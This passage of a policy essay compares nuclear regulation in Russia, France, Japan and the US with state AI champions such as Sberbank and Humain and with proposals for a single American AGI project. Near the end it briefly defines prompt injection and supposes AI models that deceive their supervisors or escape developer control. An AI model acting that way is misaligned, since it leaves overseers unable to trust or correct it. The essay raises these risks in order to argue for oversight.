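All four nuclear-armed countries keep the civilian regulator out of most weapons work, so Russia is not unusual on the fourth test, although few countries have put so much of their civilian and weapons work under one corporation. The countries differ most on the second test. The United States, France and post-Fukushima Japan have each closed a major plant, or kept one closed, against its owner's interests. In all three, the regulator had its own legal basis and did not answer to the promoter.

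### How much weight five countries can bear

State ownership is the weakest of the three explanations. Japan's NISA failed to control a private company, while France's ASN shut down four reactors belonging to state-controlled EDF. The French case disproves the claim that a state-owned industry can never have a strong regulator, but it doesn't show that ownership makes no difference. A French minister may well find it harder to ignore EDF's losses than a private firm's.

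Whether the regulator is separate from the promoter explains more. Japan and India both put the regulator under the promoter. Japan's regulator failed to act on a known danger, and India's lacked basic powers. The contrast between American power stations and weapons plants also suggests that separation matters. But the Three Mile Island accident happened under a separate regulator, so separation is at best a partial protection against accidents.

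Outside checks seem to matter most once regulation has failed or come under pressure. They exposed the problems at Rocky Flats, led to the replacement of Japan's NISA and forced a long argument over the French merger. They are also the main reason to expect that the US NRC could recover from the pressure of 2025. In Russia, Gosatomnadzor began fairly independent of the promoter but lost much of that independence by decree, which suggests that separation lasts only where someone outside the executive can defend it. The comparison therefore supports the view that Russia's arrangement is weak both because the promoter has regulatory powers and because few people can challenge how it uses them.

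That conclusion deserves only moderate confidence. Three features, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, so five countries cannot cover every combination, let alone supply several examples of each. The features also tend to occur together, because governments that tolerate critics are more likely to create separate regulators. The countries also differ in wealth, geology and reactor design, any of which could affect safety more than how regulation is organised.

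The evidence is also uneven. The world knows how NISA behaved in 2006 because a tsunami struck five years later and the Diet investigated. An equally compliant regulator might have kept a good reputation if no tsunami had hit its coast. Comparisons within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries, since much else stays the same. The best are Japan before and after 2012 and the two halves of the American nuclear industry after 1974. But Japan's reform followed a disaster that would have made almost any regulator more careful.

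## What does the Rosatom case suggest about state AI champions?

In late 2026, private American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available AI models. Some governments outside the US have picked a state AI champion, a company or programme that they own, direct or favour to lead the country's AI development. Examples are Sberbank in Russia and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The US government has no state champion, but it has put growing pressure on private developers, and some people want it to run a single national project.

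Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, said "AI is like a nuclear project" (Bryanski, 2025, *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*). He meant that AI would give great influence to the countries that led it, and he was not talking about regulators. The comparison between Sberbank's part in making AI rules and Rosatom's powers over nuclear safety is an inference from the records of the two organisations.

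### Sberbank and the Russian AI law

Sberbank is a state-controlled bank that has become a technology group. In *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021) found that state-owned firms, rather than ministries or private companies, led Russia's AI planning. In 2019 the government asked these firms to write development plans for new technologies, assigning quantum computing to Rosatom and AI to Sberbank. According to a Russian document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Sberbank agreed to prepare the AI plan for the government to approve.

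The plan called for 392 billion roubles of investment between 2020 and 2024, but this was later cut to 244 billion. Sberbank offered 112 billion of the smaller sum and meant to spend almost half of that on AI for its own business. The bank was the planner, the largest investor and one of the main customers. The government also had Sberbank draft the national AI strategy. According to Petrella and colleagues, the government kept Yandex, the country's largest technology company, in a lesser role because the Kremlin distrusted it.

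Sberbank's position has since grown stronger. It planned to invest 350 billion roubles in AI in 2026 alone, according to Haberler's *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026). Even allowing for inflation, that is a large sum compared with a plan that called for 392 billion from all sources over five years. In February President Putin put the bank's head, German Gref, on a new presidential AI commission with the defence minister and the director of the FSB, the security service. The commission coordinates AI development and analyses its "key risks and threats", according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026).

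Russia adopted its first AI law, 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026. It covers large foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The law creates two official statuses, "sovereign" and "national". A Russian company must develop a sovereign model itself at every stage, while a national model can include foreign open-source components. For either status, Russians must control the developer, the data must stay in Russia, and the model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

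Sovereign or national status gives an AI model preference in state purchasing and access to government data, and the government can reserve whole sectors for models that have it. Unnamed sources thought Sberbank's model fitted the sovereign category and Yandex's the national one, according to SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026).

The digital ministry published draft rules for awarding status in November. According to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026), an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test the model, the ministry would check the application, and the security agencies would have to agree. A government commission would then decide, on the recommendation of its AI subcommittee. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko heads a subcommittee whose full title refers to the "development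 and implementation" of AI, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026). If this is the same body, the officials responsible for spreading AI would also recommend which models pass.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, AI models and cloud services. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN* (2025) reported that he also chairs the fund and is the country's prime minister. Saudi Arabia's head of government therefore runs the AI champion's board himself, whereas Rosatom is run by a head who answers to the president who appoints him.

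The wealth fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures including Humain, according to *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Humain also put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026 and planned a venture fund to back firms that commit to using Saudi data centres, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*.

The state may soon have less control over Humain's money. Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reported that the company was looking for outside investors and aimed to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. A New York listing would require Humain to disclose much about its finances. It would not create a safety regulator, and any Saudi official who wanted to stop a Humain model would have to overrule a company chaired by the prime minister.

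### Proposals for a single American project

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Congress has not created such a programme. The most useful analysis of the idea is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call development "centralised" when only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

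Under that definition, a single project would count as centralisation even if outsiders checked its work, but strict safety rules for several competing companies would not. The President could presumably stop a government project, but whether anyone else could stop it would depend on the law that created it.

### Private companies under American pressure

The US government currently influences private AI developers partly through voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December 2026. An executive order in June had already called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

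The third way was compulsory. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

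These companies face state pressure, but the government does not own them or appoint their managers, and they compete with one another. The table compares the four arrangements.

| | Who builds | Who pays or buys | Who tests | Who can stop a model | State champion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | The bank | The bank itself and the Russian state sector | An Academy institute, under draft rules, if the bank seeks official status | The government can keep it out of some sectors | Yes |
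| Humain | The company, with foreign partners | Mainly the state wealth fund so far | Not established | The Crown Prince, as chairman | Yes |
| Single US project | One government-led team | The federal government | Undecided | The President, and anyone Congress empowers | Yes, if it existed |
| United States now | Private companies | Private customers and government | The companies, their auditors and the government | The companies, or the Commerce Department through export controls | No |

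### Do the Russian mechanisms have AI counterparts?

Six things weakened Russia's nuclear regulator or made its findings less likely to reach the public. The body promoting nuclear power wrote some of the rules, inspectors lost authority over military work, and experts could earn more in industry. The government replaced a head of the regulator who had been critical, and merged the specialist agency into a general one. Exports also gave Rosatom and the state a reason to keep bad news quiet. The parallels to AI are inferences, except where a source draws them.

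The closest parallel is in the writing of rules. Vedyakhin also chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, a group of large Russian companies. The AI Alliance (2026) states that it "played a key role in drafting the bill" on AI, and that the heads of its member companies lead working groups of a presidential AI task force. Three Sberbank employees, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), also wrote a journal article on how Russia should regulate AI, *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*

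An earlier version of the bill covered AI in general, and its title referred to state regulation. After businesses objected, the government cut it from 21 articles to 13, confined it to large models and renamed it a law on supporting AI. The Duma then passed it in all three readings within two days, according to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект* (2026). On 17 July Gref gave the main speech on AI to the upper house, as Kommersant's *Я ему про Anthropic, а он мне про Palantir* (2026) reported. The house approved the law the same day, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

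This evidence has limits. Vedyakhin was speaking to a Chinese business publication and had reason to make the Alliance sound important. Some of the loudest critics of the first draft, such as the oil company Rosneft, mainly wanted to use AI. They had a fair complaint, because the draft would have required developers to train the favoured models only on Russian data, and they warned that such rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20 to 40%. Some senators who heard Gref were more interested in the technology's faults than in its promise. Above all, Sberbank has influence like Rosatom's but lacks its legal power to issue binding regulations, so it can only persuade the government.

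The AI bill that passed its first reading also closely resembles the 1995 nuclear law in leaving military uses to other rules. The bill let federal laws or presidential acts set special terms for defence and state security, according to Moskva News Agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). But its list of exceptions was much longer than the nuclear law's, including policing, road safety, diplomacy and public administration.

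Public administration matters because it is the natural market for Sberbank's AI. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev 2026) describes Russian systems such as the bank's GigaChat as niche products that mainly serve the state sector. A broad exception for government use could therefore cover much of the AI that Sberbank sells. Nobody has yet shown that the government will use the exception this way.

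There is plenty of reason to expect the nuclear regulator's pay problem to recur in AI, but little direct evidence. Petrella and colleagues reported that Russian software developers earned about a quarter as much as their American counterparts, and that many trained people left the country. A Russian organization that tests AI therefore has to compete for staff with foreign employers as well as with Sberbank. There are no figures comparing the salaries of testers and developers at the same level.

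Outside auditors under the American plan would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they audit if those companies hire and pay them. By 2013, Russia's nuclear operators could likewise choose their safety reviewers from an approved list. The draft Russian AI rules are better on this point because they propose a single testing institute for all developers.

The 2004 merger has no exact AI counterpart in Russia, because Russia never had a specialist AI regulator. The government intends to make the digital ministry the main regulator, according to a law firm's summary, sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The same ministry helps promote Russian AI. This arrangement most resembles the ten weeks in 2004 when one minister was responsible for both the nuclear industry and its inspectors, though AI has no separate inspectors below the minister.

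Russian and Saudi AI policy also has no clear counterpart to Yuri Vishnevsky's removal in 2003. A government can remove a troublesome agency head only if it has first created an agency whose head can cause trouble. The lack of such a dismissal is therefore not evidence that critics are safe.

Exports could give a champion's owner the same motive to hide faults. Sberbank is offering "sovereign AI" to countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that worry about privacy and content in Western models (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*). A regulator that published a serious flaw in GigaChat, Sberbank's model, would help Sberbank's competitors. Lost sales would also hurt the federal budget, because dividends from large state-controlled companies are a crucial source of revenue (The Moscow Times, *Sberbank reports record 22bln profit in 2025*, 2026).

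The export motive is probably weaker in AI than in nuclear power, because a customer can replace an AI model far more easily than a reactor with a 60-year life and a Russian loan. The difference would shrink if a foreign government built Sberbank's model into its tax offices and hospitals and trained its staff to use it.

### The five tests applied to Russia's AI scheme

Russia's system of sovereign and national models is a good worked example because its rules are unusually specific. The ratings are based on the July 2026 law and the draft rules from November. The government could still change the draft rules before they take effect in March 2027.

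| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the promoter? | Weakly | The digital ministry both supports AI and regulates it, and it wrote the draft rules with the industry. Sberbank has no formal regulatory powers. |
| Able to stop work? | Weakly | The government can refuse status, but a developer can still offer a model without it. The law sets no specific penalties yet. |
| Own money and experts? | Partly | The proposed tester is outside Sberbank. Its funding for this work is unclear. |
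| Able to enter every site? | No | Only models that seek status need testing, and defence and security work can have separate rules. |
| Able to publish its findings? | Partly | The register of approved models would be public. Nothing announced so far promises publication of test results. |

If the government reserved a sector such as education for approved models, refusing to approve a model would keep it out of Russian schools, which could hurt a company that depends on the state. But a model already in use there by March 2027 could stay until September 2032, as long as its data remained in Russia. Rostekhnadzor, by contrast, can withhold the licence a civilian reactor needs before it can run.

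A perfect score would also not show what the tests are for. In a scheme under discussion in August, the developer would test its own model and an accredited laboratory would review the results. The laboratory could try prompt injection, hiding hostile commands in the text a model receives to make it break its rules. It would also check answers against Russian law and traditional values, according to SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности* (2026). The security services would separately check models for use in government systems.

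Prompt injection is a security weakness, so this part of the scheme would be useful in any country. Testing for approved values protects the state from unwelcome answers, but a laboratory could do it very well without finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Similarly, a nuclear regulator that reviewed only what a plant's staff told the public could miss dangers in the reactor.

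The current American arrangement would score differently on the same tests. The government made Anthropic withdraw two leading models for 19 days, which shows more power to stop work than anything Rostekhnadzor is known to have done to Rosatom. But the Commerce Department mainly deals with trade, and the government acted through export law instead of a published safety standard. According to The Information, the administration was also refusing in November to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether it stops models for good safety reasons or leaves a dangerous one alone for bad reasons.

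### The case for putting everything in one project

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western AGI project, but they give several good arguments for one. It could pool the computing power and researchers now split among companies. It would give spies and thieves fewer targets. It could also reduce racing, because a company that expects an American rival to release first has a reason to cut its testing short.

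The argument from scarce expertise is strongest when few people understand the technology. If only a few hundred researchers can judge whether an advanced model is safe, moving half of them into a regulator could leave both sides short. (Rosatom's supporters made a related case for unity in 2007.)

Another argument concerns who should hold the power AGI might bring. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a future in which the first project to build AGI becomes something like a world government. If that could happen, it argues, a government, or preferably a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, should lead the project rather than a private company. Voters can at least try to remove a government. The essay claims only that this scenario favours a government-led project, and it does not weigh every other consideration.

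These are serious reasons, and the Russian record bears on some of them. Giving one owner sole responsibility doesn't guarantee accountability. Nobody in Russia has publicly answered for the 2017 ruthenium release or the explosion at Nyonoksa. Removing domestic competitors doesn't remove the pressure to hurry either. Rosatom has no Russian rival, but it earns nothing from its plant in Turkey until the reactors run, and a single American AI project would still be racing against China.

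The argument about secrecy is the hardest of these to assess. Thieves who copied a dangerous model could do great harm, so a developer has to keep some things secret. In Russia, though, secrecy has extended beyond military work, as the official denials about the ruthenium release suggest. A secure AI project would need some outsiders with full clearance and the right to report to someone other than its director.

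### The case against

Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With several developers, a government that misused one system would face others with similar abilities, and a worried employee could take a job elsewhere. A single project would remove both limits. Overall, Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, and only tentatively guess that it would be bad.

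They also doubt some of the benefits. One large project could become bureaucratic, and less competition could mean fewer new ideas. A longer American lead might calm the race with China by giving the United States time to be careful, or it might frighten China into going faster. Even the security benefit is uncertain, because a government might be able to protect several projects to a high standard, and a merged project could employ just as many people who might leak its secrets.

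Kiselev's objection is mainly economic and draws on Russia's experience. He argues that technology stagnates where a small circle holds political power and courts do not protect property. In 2021, Petrella and colleagues raised similar doubts about relying on state-owned firms, which they found were generally less productive than private ones and faced too little competition. Neither argument is about safety, but a champion that has fallen behind may press for faster approval to catch up, and a government that has staked its prestige on the champion may be inclined to agree.

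The Russian case is mainly about who checks the projects, which is a separate choice from how many there should be, the subject of much of this debate. France has a single state-owned operator of nuclear power stations and a strong outside regulator. A government could in principle do the same in AI by building a single project and giving an independent agency the right to inspect it and halt its training runs. It could also confine the project to pre-training and let private companies compete to turn the results into products, so that the people who built the most powerful model would not also control its uses.

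American history suggests that putting a state AI project under an outside regulator would take deliberate effort. The Energy Department went on regulating its own weapons plants long after nuclear power stations had an outside regulator. A secret AI project with military customers would be more like a weapons plant than a power station. Unless Congress required an outside regulator from the start, the project would probably end up regulating itself.

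Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several, instead of trying to bring about a single project. The Russian experience supports that advice on one point, since an AI regulator whose powers came only from executive orders could lose them as easily as Gosatomnadzor lost oversight of military sites.

### Where the analogy is weak

The most obvious difference is that the Russian state owns Rosatom, whereas private companies lead AI development. This makes the Russian lesson weaker for the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI can challenge the government in court, and an official who finds a fault in one company's model isn't damaging a state enterprise. The lesson still has some relevance there, because Japan's regulator failed to control a private company before Fukushima. The difference hardly exists for Sberbank and Humain,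 which are state-controlled.

There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA's safety standards. The IAEA's reviewers could cite specific requirements that Rosatom's transport role broke, but a visiting team of AI experts would have no agreed text to check the Russian scheme against. The August discussions in Moscow had the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody had worked out how to turn ideas such as justice and historical memory into technical criteria.

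Where no fixed standard exists, the case for an independent regulator is on balance stronger, because more depends on the judgement of the person deciding, and so on who employs that person. An independent agency with no standard to apply might be arbitrary, which is a good reason to develop standards quickly. But a country does not have to wait for them before setting up a regulator. Russia set up its nuclear regulator three years before the Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature.

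AI models also change and spread much faster than reactors. A developer may release several new versions in the months it takes to review the safety of one nuclear plant, so an approval can quickly go out of date. Specialists interviewed about the Russian scheme wanted rules for retesting a model after each update. The nuclear method of long reviews and resident inspectors is therefore a poor guide for regulating AI.

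The speed of copying also strengthens the case for letting regulators stop work early. An inspector can shut down a reactor because its location is known, and a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, or a thief has copied it, no regulator can recall it. The power to stop work therefore has to apply before release, and in some cases before training finishes, when usually only the developer knows what the model can do.

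The last difference between the nuclear industry and AI is that nuclear hazards leave physical traces. Foreign scientists used them to trace the 2017 ruthenium cloud to the Urals, despite Russia's denials. If an AI company or a state laboratory found in private tests that a model had deceived its supervisors, no instrument abroad would detect it, and foreign governments would have to rely on leaks or the developer's honesty. The Russian lesson about secrecy therefore applies much more strongly to unreleased models.

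The comparison with Rosatom is weaker for AI models already in public use. A researcher in another country can't inspect the pipes at Mayak, but can put thousands of questions to a released model and publish the answers. Rivals and customers also look for faults every day. But these outsiders can check only the version a developer releases, and a state champion that worked mainly for its country's army and security services might never release its most dangerous model.

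Vedyakhin admitted that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing power and that the gap would probably grow, so for now a badly supervised GigaChat is likely to do less damage than a badly supervised frontier model. The Russian AI arrangement matters more because a stronger state might copy it. The countries closest to the frontier still have time to choose a different one.
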